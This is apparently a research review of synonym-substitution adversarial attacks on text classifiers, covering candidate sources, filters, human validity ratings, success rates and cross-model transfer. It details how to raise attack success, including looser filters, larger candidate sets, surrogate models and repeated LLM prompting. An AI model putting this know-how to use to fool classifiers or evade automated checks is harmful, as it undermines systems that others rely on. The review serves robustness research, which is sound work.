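The word-vector filter accepts a swap if the cosine between the two words' counter-fitted vectors is above a threshold. Chiang and Lee measured how well this separates right-sense synonyms from each kind of bad swap. Precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that the filter accepts. The area under the precision-recall curve combines the two across all thresholds, and is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for random guessing.

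| Right-sense synonyms against | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Wrong-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Word forms | 0.433 |

The filter is excellent at removing antonyms, which counter-fitting was designed to do, and good at removing unrelated words. It can't do much about wrong senses, because the cosine between "recommend" and "urge" is the same in every sentence. It does worse than chance on word forms because "recommends" tends to be closer to "recommend" than any real synonym is, so raising the threshold tends to remove the synonyms first.

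A sentence encoder takes context into account, so it could in principle do better. To test this, Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words of a news story with words of a single type, then measured the result's similarity to the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler and BAE also use. Antonyms lowered the similarity by about as much as synonyms did, and right-sense and wrong-sense synonyms scored equally well. Even with random common words, the average similarity stayed above roughly 0.80. Many attacks set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower.

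Other encoders had similar trouble. Two smaller models trained specifically to rate sentence similarity were better at spotting antonyms, but still couldn't separate right senses from wrong ones very well. all-mpnet-base-v2, then the best encoder in a widely used library, was no better suited to filtering than the Universal Sentence Encoder. It was still in use in 2025, when *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* relied on it to check that texts altered with WordNet or a masked language model stayed close to the originals.

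Another automatic measure, BLEURT, a model that rates how close two texts are in meaning, seems equally insensitive. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024) loosened BERT-Attack by raising the number of candidates from 36 to 72 and accepting less probable ones. They note that the extra words are less related to the originals. Yet across five datasets and three victim models, the average BLEURT score never fell by more than 0.01.

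The grammar checker was LanguageTool, an open-source program with thousands of hand-written rules. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which it found no errors and put verbs into the wrong form, producing sentences such as "IBM to hires even more new workers". They changed 4.37 verbs per text on average, but LanguageTool reported only 0.97 errors per text.

TextFooler's similarity and part-of-speech filters seem to leave the share of synonyms almost unchanged between the raw candidate lists and the finished adversarial examples. In the counter-fitted lists, 0.7% of candidates were right-sense synonyms, 3.4% were wrong-sense synonyms and 91% were "others". Among the 49,510 words that TextFooler swapped into AG News stories, the shares were 0.8%, 3.3% and 91%. The comparison isn't exact, because TextFooler draws on 50 candidates rather than 30.

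Part of the problem is how attacks apply the sentence filter. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) point out in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that TextFooler, as implemented in the TextAttack library, compares each new version of the text with the previous version instead of the original. Each swap can therefore pass even if the final text differs greatly from the original. When they compared every version with the original at the same threshold, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

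### What human readers say

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as preserving both meaning and grammar. Later human evaluations were much less favourable, partly because the questions were more precise. Morris and colleagues argue that people will call two long texts "similar" if they differ by only a few words, even when those words change the meaning. So they asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). Both attacks use counter-fitted vectors.

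Morris and colleagues also report that LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, found new grammatical errors in 38% of the altered texts. The true share is probably higher, because LanguageTool misses most wrong verb forms.

Hauser and colleagues compared the sources more directly by asking people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether swaps from four attacks preserved the meaning. For each attack, they showed 100 swaps as word pairs alone and another 100 within a short stretch of text. When people saw only the words, PWWS, which uses WordNet, averaged 3.83, almost the same as the 3.88 for TextFooler, which uses counter-fitted vectors. In context, PWWS fell to 2.70 and TextFooler to 3.47. This fits Chiang and Lee's finding that most of PWWS's swaps are synonyms in the wrong sense. In context, 13% of PWWS's swaps averaged above 5 ("somewhat agree"), a little below Chiang and Lee's 16–20%.

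Workers can misread even a precise question. In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning. Hauser and colleagues then added a note explaining that the question was about meaning, not whether both words fit the sentence, and rejected workers who failed test items.

A swap can change the meaning without changing the correct label. Morris and colleagues quote a review in which TextFooler turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction". The new phrase is strange, but most readers would probably still take it as praise. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) measured how often the original label still fits. In the study, 378 people read short reviews altered by nine attacks, mixed with unaltered ones, and judged whether each was positive or negative. The table compares the results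 with those of Hauser and colleagues.

| Attack | Source | Swaps rated above 5 out of 7 for meaning, in context | Texts that people labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, word visible | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | BERT, word hidden | 3% | 55.4% |
| Unaltered texts | – | – | 88.8% |

Both studies rank the attacks in the same order. The gap between TextFooler and the two BERT attacks is too large to be due to chance, though some gaps between neighbouring rows could be. Guessing between two labels would give 50% accuracy, so readers could learn very little about the original sentiment from BAE's examples. TextFooler's examples were not significantly harder to label than the unaltered reviews.

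Differences between the attacks' filters can't easily explain BAE's poor result, because BAE had the worst ratings despite having the strictest sentence filter. Hauser and colleagues list a minimum sentence similarity of 0.936 for BAE, 0.878 for TextFooler and 0.2 for BERT-Attack, while PWWS has no such filter. BAE probably did badly because BERT predicts replacements without the original word as input, and the sentence encoder doesn't detect when a replacement reverses the meaning.

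The HowNet attack also did poorly in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, where 63.5% of its examples were correctly labelled. Zang and colleagues had got better results for it on SST-2, using 200 examples per attack. When the attacks targeted a BiLSTM, people gave the original label to 70.5% of the HowNet examples, 72.0% of the WordNet examples and 65.5% of the word-vector examples. When they targeted BERT, the figures were 72.0%, 66.5% and 74.5%, which reverses the order of WordNet and word vectors. None of these differences between sources was statistically significant, but people gave the original label to unaltered sentences 90.0% of the time, significantly more often than for any of the attacks.

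The three sources may still differ in quality, because with 200 examples each, two attacks would have to differ by about nine percentage points for the difference to be significant. Zang and colleagues didn't test BERT as a source, but the BERT-based BAE had one of the two lowest scores in the later study. The evidence that BERT's candidates are worse than counter-fitted ones is therefore fairly strong, while the ranking of WordNet, HowNet and counter-fitted vectors is less certain.

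How strictly an attack filters its candidates can matter as much as where they come from. When Zang and colleagues relaxed the filters on the vector-based attack, its success rate rose, but the share of examples that kept their label fell from 65.5% to 59.5% against the BiLSTM and from 74.5% to 56.5% against BERT.

### How many whole attacks are valid?

An attack usually changes several words, and one bad swap can spoil the text. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every swap in it preserves the meaning. If q is the share of single swaps that do so, and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, they estimate the share of valid attacks as

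Σ p(i) · qⁱ

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, 5.8% if it changes two and 1.4% if it changes three. Based on how many words the successful attacks changed, Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's are valid, slightly fewer of PWWS's, under 2% of BERT-Attack's and about 1% of BAE's. They therefore claim that 96–99% of the attacks don't preserve meaning.

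The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues admit that they aren't, but argue that the estimate is probably too high, because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes even if each would be fine on its own. However, good swaps may also cluster in the same texts, which would have the opposite effect. For example, if every text had the same number of swaps, and 24% of texts contained only good swaps while the rest contained only bad ones, then 24% of swaps would be good and 24% of attacks would be valid, however many words they changed. The true share of valid attacks could therefore be higher or lower than the estimate.

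The number of valid examples also depends on what the swaps must preserve. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers still gave the original label to 86% of TextFooler's examples, so most count as valid if only the sentiment has to survive. That is arguably the more relevant standard for testing a sentiment classifier, but an attacker who wants to spread a particular false claim needs the swaps to preserve that claim.

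Harder tasks and stricter agreement rules give much lower figures. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the *Adversarial GLUE* test set from 14 kinds of attack, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack, the HowNet attack, typos and rewritten sentences. They kept an example only if at least four of five annotators agreed on a label and it matched the original. About 10% of the generated examples passed. Their tasks include sentence pairs like those of SNLI, where a small change in meaning is more likely to change the correct label than in a film review.

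### Can stricter filters rescue the method?

Morris and colleagues tested whether the attacks just need better settings. They asked people which swaps were acceptable and raised TextFooler's thresholds to match. The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between word vectors and 0.98 between sentence vectors. It also rejects any text in which LanguageTool finds a new error.

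The average rating for preserved meaning rose from 3.05–3.41, depending on the dataset, to 3.94–4.18. People also became less accurate at telling altered texts from real ones, falling from 69.2% to 58.8% (guessing would give 50%). But the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

Most of this drop came from the word-vector threshold. Without it, the success rate rose back to 53–87%. Removing the sentence filter instead gave 23–45%, and removing the grammar check changed the rate by less than two percentage points.

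Chiang and Lee looked at what TFAdjusted actually swaps on AG News:

| Type of swap | TextFooler | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Right-sense synonyms | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| Wrong-sense synonyms | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Word forms | 5.0% | 43.2% |
| Others | 90.9% | 42.9% |

The biggest increase is in replacements that are other forms of the original word, as expected from the test of the word-vector filter. One altered headline reads "Venezuela Prepares for Chavez Recall Voted". The stricter attack keeps more of the meaning, but often by introducing grammatical errors that LanguageTool doesn't detect. So the 0% rate of new errors that Morris and colleagues report for TFAdjusted only means that its output passes the grammar checker built into the attack.

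The table gives another reason to doubt the WordNet standard. Only about 14% of TFAdjusted's swaps are WordNet synonyms of either kind, yet people on average agreed that its changes preserved the meaning. This is partly because some swaps only change a word's form, but many of the "others" that pass such a high threshold are probably near-synonyms that WordNet omits. This inference is tentative because people rated film and customer reviews, while Chiang and Lee analysed news.

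Hauser and colleagues object that the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 also reject many swaps that people accept. They tested lower thresholds, always comparing with the original text. With thresholds of 0.7 for words and 0.90 for sentences, TextFooler succeeded on 11.6% of AG News stories and 25.2% of Yelp reviews. Raising the word threshold to 0.8 reduced these rates to 7.5% and 11.1%. Even fairly moderate filters therefore remove most of the attack's successes.

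None of these thresholds addresses wrong senses. Chiang and Lee recommend that attacks using WordNet first identify the word's sense and take synonyms only from the matching set. They didn't run such an attack, so its success rate is unknown. It might lose fewer than four fifths of its successes, because the search could try other swaps once the bad ones were gone. Chiang and Lee also note that even a synonym with the right sense can sound wrong in context.

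### Language models as proposers and checkers

Large language models can read a word in context and follow an instruction to keep the meaning, so they might do both jobs better. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes an attack on a language model that also supplies the replacements. The attacker tells the model to replace words with synonyms without changing the meaning, then gives it the new text to classify. If the model still gets the label right, the attacker tries again, up to twenty times. The instruction doesn't guarantee valid swaps, and repeated attempts may favour swaps that change the meaning, since these are more likely to change the label.

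The older sources are still in use. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026), an attack on models that combine images and text, uses counter-fitted vectors because masked language models often propose words with a different meaning, and the human ratings support this choice. It uses BERT-Attack's method only for words that have no counter-fitted vector.

On some questions, language models are about as reliable as human checkers. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a language model and two people judged whether 150 altered texts still meant the same as the originals. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.68 between the model and one person, 0.64 between the model and the other, and 0.63 between the two people. Even so, people themselves often disagree about whether two texts mean the same.

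Synonym swaps often change meaning only slightly, and small changes are harder to catch. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested language models as judges of edited texts, though the edits weren't synonym attacks. The model gpt-oss-120b agreed with the majority of human annotators on whether an opinion had stayed the same in 92% of cases, about as often as a single annotator did. But it accepted 58–68% of the changes planted to make an opinion clearly stronger or weaker. Requiring a second model, Qwen3-32B, to approve the edits cut this to 18% or less. The procedure also rejected half of the edits that were correct according to the human labels, partly because of awkward wording or changes that those labels didn't cover. An attack with such a checker would probably produce far fewer bad examples than one with a sentence encoder, but it would also lose many good ones.

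## How much does the source change the attack's success rate?

When Yoo and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier for Yelp reviews, they succeeded on 39.5% of texts with counter-fitted vectors, 63.2% with WordNet and 93.2% with HowNet. All three attacks used the same greedy search, which at each step tries every candidate for every word and keeps the swap that lowers the model's confidence most. They also attacked BERT classifiers for MR and SNLI, and repeated all the attacks with nine other search methods. The table gives the greedy search's success rate first, then the range across all ten methods in brackets.

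| Dataset | Counter-fitted vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 39.5% (29.9–47.2) | 63.2% (53.7–74.9) | 93.2% (72.3–96.6) |
| MR | 20.6% (17.0–21.8) | 59.4% (53.4–65.8) | 78.6% (48.8–82.4) |
| SNLI | 19.8% (18.3–20.1) | 49.6% (46.2–52.6) | 87.3% (68.4–89.4) |

An LSTM, an older kind of neural network, was easier to fool, but the sources ranked in the same order. With greedy search, the three success rates were 53.0%, 80.0% and 98.2% on Yelp and 38.4%, 74.2% and 87.6% on MR.

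Changing the source generally affected the success rate more than changing the search did. On MR, moving from counter-fitted vectors to HowNet raised the greedy search's success rate by 58 percentage points, while the best and worst of the ten searches were less than 5 points apart with counter-fitted vectors. On all three datasets, even the search that replaces words in random order succeeded more often with WordNet than any of the ten did with counter-fitted vectors.

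The search method mattered more with HowNet, and on MR it affected which source looked better. Greedy search put HowNet 19 points ahead of WordNet. TextFooler's search takes less computation because it ranks the words once by deletion and then works down the list. With that search, HowNet reached 53.6% and WordNet 54.0%. On SNLI, switching from greedy search to TextFooler's lowered HowNet's success rate by only 2.5 points, so the MR result isn't a general rule.

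### Different sources, different filters

Yoo and colleagues wanted to compare search methods, so they only needed to keep the filters fixed within each source. Between sources, the filters differed:

- Counter-fitted vectors: a cosine of at least 0.9 between the two words' vectors, and a BERTScore of at least 0.9 between the two texts. (BERTScore matches up the words of two texts by their BERT vectors and rates how similar the texts are.)
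- HowNet: a BERTScore of at least 0.9.
- WordNet: a similarity of at least 0.9 according to the Universal Sentence Encoder.

All three also required the new word to be the same part of speech as the original. Yoo and colleagues didn't apply the word-vector filter to HowNet and WordNet because some words in those databases might have no vector, and because the researchers assumed that words from a curated database would be similar in meaning anyway.

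HowNet's lead could therefore have three causes. HowNet offers more candidates, its candidates went through fewer filters than the counter-fitted ones, and its words may be better at fooling a classifier.

The filters explain much of the poor result for counter-fitted vectors. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) counted how many neighbours pass the 0.9 threshold. The average word in the vector file has 0.72 such neighbours, and words with at least one have 2.63 on average, so nearly three quarters of the vocabulary has none. The BERTScore and part-of-speech filters then remove some of the few that remain.

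Berger and colleagues attacked the same BERT classifiers with the same greedy search, first with these filters and then with none. Without filters, the attack could use any of a word's 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors, and its success rate rose from 20.6% to 100% on MR and from 19.9% to 100% on SNLI. Counter-fitted vectors had been the weakest source, but without filters they beat the filtered HowNet attack on both datasets. The order in the table therefore can't be read as a ranking of the sources themselves. Nor does this result show that counter-fitted vectors are the most effective source, since HowNet and WordNet would presumably also do better without filters.

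The strict filters also explain why the choice of search hardly mattered with counter-fitted vectors. If most words have no permitted replacement and the rest have two or three, even a simple search can try nearly every option.

Filters can also reverse the order of HowNet and WordNet. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, ran one search method with the sources and filters of four earlier attacks. Their search ranks words partly by how much attention a separate model pays to them and partly by how much a sample of replacements lowers the victim's confidence. It then replaces words greedily in that order. These are its success rates against BERT:

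| Source | Filters | IMDB | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | Word similarity and language-model score, as in the genetic attack | 71.1% | 84.4% | 81.9% |
| Counter-fitted vectors | Sentence similarity of at least 0.84, same part of speech | 98.4% | 93.2% | 86.2% |
| HowNet | Sentence similarity of at least 0.84, same part of speech | 97.4% | 91.6% | 56.1% |
| WordNet | Same part of speech | 96.4% | 92.6% | 95.1% |

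MNLI contains sentence pairs like those in SNLI, but taken from more varied kinds of text. The attack changed only the first sentence of each pair. The texts average about ten words.

On IMDB, the two versions of the counter-fitted source are 27 points apart, while the last three rows are within 2 points of one another. The settings of a single source can matter far more than the choice between sources. Filter strictness doesn't explain all of the 27-point gap, because the genetic attack also keeps only 4 candidates per word, while TextFooler allows up to 50.

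HowNet's success rate was 38 points higher than WordNet's on SNLI in Yoo and colleagues' experiments, but 39 points lower on MNLI here. In both cases, the source with the lower rate was the one whose altered texts had to pass the sentence-encoder filter. Chiang and Lee found that this filter lets a lot through in a news story, but a single swap changes a tenth of a ten-word sentence. The filter probably accounts for part of the reversal, but it can't be the only cause, because counter-fitted vectors reached 86.2% on MNLI with the same sentence filter as HowNet.

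The attacks in the second and third rows of the table use the same search and filters but different synonym sources. On long reviews, counter-fitted vectors and HowNet did about equally well, but on MNLI, counter-fitted vectors were 30 points ahead. They offered up to 50 neighbours per word, several times as many as HowNet usually has, so either the number of candidates or the words themselves could explain the gap on MNLI.

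### What do more candidates add?

Berger and colleagues also ran some very simple attacks, which give the clearest evidence on how the number of candidates affects success. Two of them go through the words in random order and draw on the same 50 counter-fitted neighbours for each word. The first tries all 50 and keeps the best, while the second tries one at random and keeps it if it helps. Without filters, the first succeeded on 99.6% of MR texts and the second on 68.3%. On SNLI, the rates were 100% and 70.0%.

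Both attacks draw on the same lists and so offer the same kind of word, which means the extra 30 points or so come from being able to try more candidates. But going from 1 candidate to 50 is a much bigger step than going from WordNet's 3 or so to HowNet's 11 to 14. Even with one random replacement per word, the weaker attack fooled BERT on more than two thirds of the texts, although it changed about half the words in a successful MR example.

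Each additional candidate seems to help the attack less than the one before. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran five greedy attacks against BERT on AG News and IMDB, varying the maximum number of candidates per word, K, from 10 to 70. Accuracy under attack fell as K rose, but the decline slowed. On AG News, it changed little beyond K = 50, which they then used as the limit for both datasets when comparing defences.

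Their versions of TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger all take candidates from word vectors, so their PWWS doesn't use WordNet. They call the vectors GloVe, but they used the TextAttack library, which loads the counter-fitted Paragram file for TextFooler. A vector source lists the most similar words first, so raising K adds candidates that are less and less similar to the original word. Li and colleagues warn that a large K lowers the quality of the examples for this reason. The curves therefore reflect both the number of candidates and their declining quality.

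Zang and colleagues compared three sources and counted the candidates from each. With a greedy search on 1,000 correctly classified texts per dataset, they obtained these results:

| Dataset | Source | Candidates per word | Success against BiLSTM | Success against BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Vectors with language-model filter | 3.44 | 80.9% | 62.5% |
| IMDB | WordNet | 3.55 | 87.2% | 73.0% |
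| IMDB | HowNet | 13.92 | 95.2% | 80.5% |
| SST-2 | Vectors with language-model filter | 3.27 | 69.0% | 56.2% |
| SST-2 | WordNet | 3.08 | 73.3% | 64.6% |
| SST-2 | HowNet | 10.97 | 87.7% | 74.8% |
| SNLI | Vectors with language-model filter | 3.42 | 47.7% | 42.4% |
| SNLI | WordNet | 3.14 | 57.7% | 52.7% |
| SNLI | HowNet | 12.87 | 70.4% | 66.3% |

HowNet has roughly four times as many candidates as WordNet, but its success rate is only 7 to 15 points higher. In a 17-word SST-2 sentence, the 25% limit on changed words allows up to four swaps. With 3 candidates per word, the attacker can produce about 212,000 altered texts. With 11, the total is about 35.8 million, which is 168 times as many. Yet on SST-2, HowNet beat WordNet by only 10 points against BERT and 14 against the BiLSTM. Evidently, many sentences on which the attack fails with WordNet also can't be attacked successfully with HowNet,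 at least when the search is greedy.

Against BERT, HowNet's lead over WordNet is also much smaller here than in Yoo and colleagues' greedy-search results, where it was 19 to 38 points. The figures aren't directly comparable because the victim models, texts and searches differ. Zang and colleagues also didn't apply a sentence-similarity filter to WordNet's candidates, which probably helps explain why WordNet did relatively better in their experiments.

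The greedy results are the safest to use, because the paper gives the same six success rates for word vectors with particle swarm optimisation and for HowNet with the genetic algorithm. This must be a copying error, since the two attacks changed different shares of the words. The figures probably belong to the word vectors. Zang and colleagues state that HowNet consistently did better than the other sources, but if the figures were HowNet's, WordNet would beat it against BERT with the genetic algorithm on SST-2 (78.4% to 74.4%) and SNLI (56.0% to 53.1%).

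The unaffected figures also show that a better search can make up for a smaller source. Against BERT on SST-2, WordNet with particle swarm optimisation succeeded on 80.9% of texts, more than HowNet with greedy search (74.8%). On IMDB, the success rates were 96.2% and 80.5%. HowNet with particle swarm optimisation did better still, at 91.2% on SST-2 and 98.7% on IMDB.

No search method can make up for a source that offers too few candidates. *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested Chinese as well as English. The Chinese version of WordNet offered an average of 0.27 candidates, while a source built from BERT's internal vectors offered 17.06. Against a BERT classifier for Chinese news headlines, the attack succeeded 15.6% of the time with WordNet and 95.0% with the BERT vectors. On descriptions of financial accounts on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, the rates were 32.8% and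 96.8%. WordNet's lack of coverage is very likely the main reason for these gaps.

No attack in these studies gave HowNet and WordNet the same number of candidates and the same filters. An easy test would be to pick about three of HowNet's candidates at random for each word and measure how much of HowNet's lead over WordNet remained.

### Does it matter which words the source offers?

Within a single source, the choice of words has a large effect. Berger and colleagues ran two more versions of the attack that tries just one neighbour per word. One always takes the closest of the 50 counter-fitted neighbours and the other always takes the farthest. All three versions try the same number of candidates, so the differences come from which words they try:

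| Neighbour tried | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Closest | 55.5% | 58.0% |
| Random | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| Farthest | 78.3% | 81.0% |

Less similar replacements changed the prediction more often. Some of the new predictions may well be right, since such replacements are more likely to change the meaning of the text. Poor synonyms can therefore help give a source a high success rate.

Zang and colleagues' results suggest a similar difference between sources. WordNet and the filtered word vectors offer about the same number of candidates, but attacks using WordNet had a higher success rate in all six comparisons, by 4 to 11 percentage points. The number of candidates is unlikely to explain this difference, since WordNet offered slightly fewer on SST-2 and SNLI.

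One likely reason is that the vector-based source uses a language model to keep the words that best fit the surrounding text, while WordNet has no such check. Chiang and Lee found that most of PWWS's successful replacements are synonyms in the wrong sense, and a classifier may be easier to fool with a word that looks odd in its sentence. But two sources with the same average number of candidates per word can still differ on individual words. WordNet has no synonym for "pie" and many for some common verbs. If it has more candidates for the words that matter most to the classifier, it could do better even if the candidates themselves are no different in kind.

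Li and colleagues ran a fairly well-matched comparison on AG News between TextFooler, which takes its substitutes from word vectors, and BERT-Attack, which takes them from a masked language model. Each attack could try up to 50 candidates per word, change up to 30% of the words and make up to 50 queries for each word in the text, and had to keep sentence similarity at 0.84 or higher. TextFooler succeeded on 79.6% of texts and BERT-Attack on 71.0%. Both attacks rank the words and then replace them greedily, though they measure a word's importance differently. So under similar limits, a masked language model doesn't necessarily fool BERT more often than word vectors do.

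Wang and colleagues' English results favour a contextual source, but theirs works differently from BERT-Attack's. They took 22,271 common words, collected up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each, and stored BERT's vector for the word in each sentence. To replace a word, the attack finds the 700 stored vectors closest to the word's vector in the input sentence and keeps the words that appear more than eight times among them. For "experienced", this produces "skilled" and "trained" in "experienced sales rep", but "encountered" and "saw" in "what I've experienced here".

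They ran the attack separately with this source and with WordNet, using the same search. It was a white-box attack, which means that the attacker could see inside the victim model. The model fails here if it gives any wrong label:

| Dataset and victim model | WordNet (2.38 candidates) | BERT vectors (4.46 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp, BERT | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Yelp, LSTM | 47.9% | 67.3% |
| SNLI, BERT | 53.8% | 90.2% |
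| SNLI, LSTM | 40.7% | 76.5% |

On SNLI, the contextual source is 36 points ahead against both the LSTM and BERT. It has nearly twice as many candidates, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the gap, since HowNet gained at most 15 points over WordNet from having about four times as many. The comparison is only suggestive because the searches were so different. The contextual source also doesn't seem to benefit much from being built with the same kind of model it attacks, since its lead on SNLI is as large against the LSTM as against BERT.

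Its words might be especially effective on SNLI because they are often related words rather than synonyms. The neighbours of "bird" include "parrot" and "pigeons", and those of "keyboard", in the musical sense, include "violin" and "guitarist". If the first sentence of a pair mentions a bird, it doesn't follow that the bird is a parrot, so such a swap could change the correct answer. Wang and colleagues asked people to label altered Yelp reviews, and 93.9% of the answers were correct, compared with 95.6% for unaltered reviews. But the altered reviews came from an attack that combined both sources with misspellings, so the ratings are weak evidence about either source alone, and they don't cover SNLI.

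One experiment seems to show almost no difference between WordNet and BERT. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, an attack on IMDB reviews used either WordNet synonyms or up to five words that BERT predicted for a masked position. When the attack chose words greedily and made at most 15 swaps, it succeeded on 56% of texts with WordNet and 55% with BERT.

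The results are too similar to be convincing. The paper gives 12 pairs of figures for accuracy under attack with a limit of 3, 5 or 15 swaps. In 10 of these pairs, the two sources have the same accuracy to a tenth of a percentage point, and the average numbers of queries are almost identical too. Two sources that offer different words should rarely produce such close matches. The experiment or the tables may contain an error, so the results are only weak evidence that the source makes no difference.

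### Are the extra successes worth having?

Loosening the filters raises the success rate, but some of the new successes are texts whose correct label has changed. Zang and colleagues showed this for the vector-based genetic attack by collecting human labels. For the looser version, they raised the number of neighbours from 8 to 20 and the maximum distance from 0.5 to 1, and kept 10 candidates after the language-model filter instead of 4.

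Multiplying the success rate by the share of examples that kept their original label gives a rough estimate of how often the attack produced a valid example:

| | BiLSTM, original filters | BiLSTM, looser filters | BERT, original filters | BERT, looser filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 67.7% | 90.3% | 66.2% | 83.5% |
| Examples that kept their label | 65.5% | 59.5% | 74.5% | 56.5% |
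| Valid successes, as a share of attacked texts | 44% | 54% | 49% | 47% |

Against the BiLSTM, the success rate rose by 23 points and the share of valid successes by about 9. Against BERT, the success rate rose by 17 points, but the share of valid successes fell from 49% to 47%, a change well within the margin of error for 200 examples. The success rate alone would have made BERT look much more vulnerable to the looser attack.

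The same calculation gives about 66% for the HowNet attack against either model, so its higher success rate on SST-2 doesn't come only from invalid examples. But that attack used particle swarm optimisation, while the vector-based one used a genetic algorithm, so the search method may explain part of the difference. Zang and colleagues had people label examples from only one search method per source. Their greedy-search results give a better comparison of success rates, but nobody labelled the HowNet or word-vector examples from that search, so we don't know how many of the successful ones were valid.

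## Do adversarial examples fool models other than the one they were made for?

Some adversarial examples also fool other models, but how many do depends heavily on both the model they were made for and the model they are tested on. In one large study of AG News classifiers, examples made against models with GloVe word vectors fooled models with other word vectors nearly half the time, but fooled BERT and closely related models only about one time in six.

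Transfer matters most to attackers who can query the target only a few times or not at all. They attack another model in its place, called the surrogate.

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018) tested this with misspellings instead of synonyms. It used LSTM and BiLSTM classifiers as surrogates and targets, some with GloVe vectors and some with randomly initialised ones. Most of the examples also fooled the other classifiers, even those with different word vectors. This is probably because a misspelling usually produces a word the classifier has never seen. A word-based classifier treats all unseen words alike, whichever vectors it uses for known words. Synonym swaps sometimes work the same way, when the replacement is a word the classifier hasn't seen.

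### Sixty-three models, one synonym source

*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) compared 63 kinds of classifier on AG News and MR. Sixty combine three architectures (LSTM, BiLSTM and CNN, a network that detects short patterns of neighbouring words) with three or four depths and six kinds of input. Four of the inputs are whole words, with vectors that start out random or come from GloVe, word2vec or fastText. The fifth is single characters. The sixth combines words and characters and uses ELMo, an older pre-trained model that gives a word different vectors in different sentences. The other three classifiers are BERT and its variants RoBERTa and ALBERT, which split text into pieces of words.

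The researchers attacked all of these with PWWS and the genetic attack, always taking candidates from WordNet. They removed the genetic attack's language-model filter because it would have discarded 65% of the candidates on average. They left out BAE and BERT-Attack, whose candidates may not be synonyms. The study therefore keeps the synonym source constant and measures how the choice of models affects transfer.

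For each surrogate model and dataset, they attacked 1,000 test texts, picked 500 successful adversarial examples at random and tested the other models on them. The transfer rate is the share of these examples that the target model misclassifies.

Raw transfer rates can mislead, because some targets are easier to fool than others. If examples made against model C fool model A 70% of the time and model B 50% of the time, the difference may only mean that A is the weaker model. So Yuan and colleagues trained two copies of each target with the same design but different random starting values, made examples against one copy and tested them on the other. They call the share that fools the second copy the base transfer rate. If this rate is 90% for A and 60% for B, C's examples fall 20 points short of it on A and 10 points short on B, so they transfer better to B after allowing for how easily each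 target is fooled.

The researchers then changed one feature of the surrogate at a time and measured how far its examples fell short of the base rate, in percentage points:

| What differs between surrogate and target | AG News, PWWS | MR, PWWS | AG News, genetic | MR, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation (words, characters or word pieces) | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
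| Type of word vectors | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Depth | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

An attacker who uses PWWS therefore loses nearly 29 points on average by guessing the target's tokenisation wrongly, compared with about 7 for guessing the wrong number of layers. The order is the same in all four columns, but the gaps are much smaller for the genetic attack. The differences alone don't show whether the genetic attack's examples transferred well to every kind of model or badly to all of them.

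### Transfer in one direction

The next table gives transfer rates on AG News under PWWS, without subtracting the base rate. Each figure is an average over several architectures and depths.

| Surrogate | Target: random vectors | Target: GloVe | Target: characters | Target: ELMo | Target: BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 45.7% | 38.9% | 21.4% | 31.5% | 16.6% |
| GloVe | 48.1% | 50.3% | 21.9% | 33.6% | 17.4% |
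| Characters | 26.1% | 23.3% | 38.6% | 30.0% | 18.6% |
| ELMo | 40.6% | 37.9% | 25.6% | 67.9% | 21.6% |
| BERT family | 34.8% | 32.9% | 32.8% | 40.8% | 39.6% |

Examples made against GloVe models fooled models with random starting vectors 48.1% of the time, slightly more often than examples made against other random-vector models did (45.7%). Examples made against random-vector models fooled GloVe models 38.9% of the time. The imbalance is larger between GloVe models and the BERT family. Examples made against GloVe models fooled BERT models 17.4% of the time, while examples made against BERT models fooled GloVe models 32.9% of the time.

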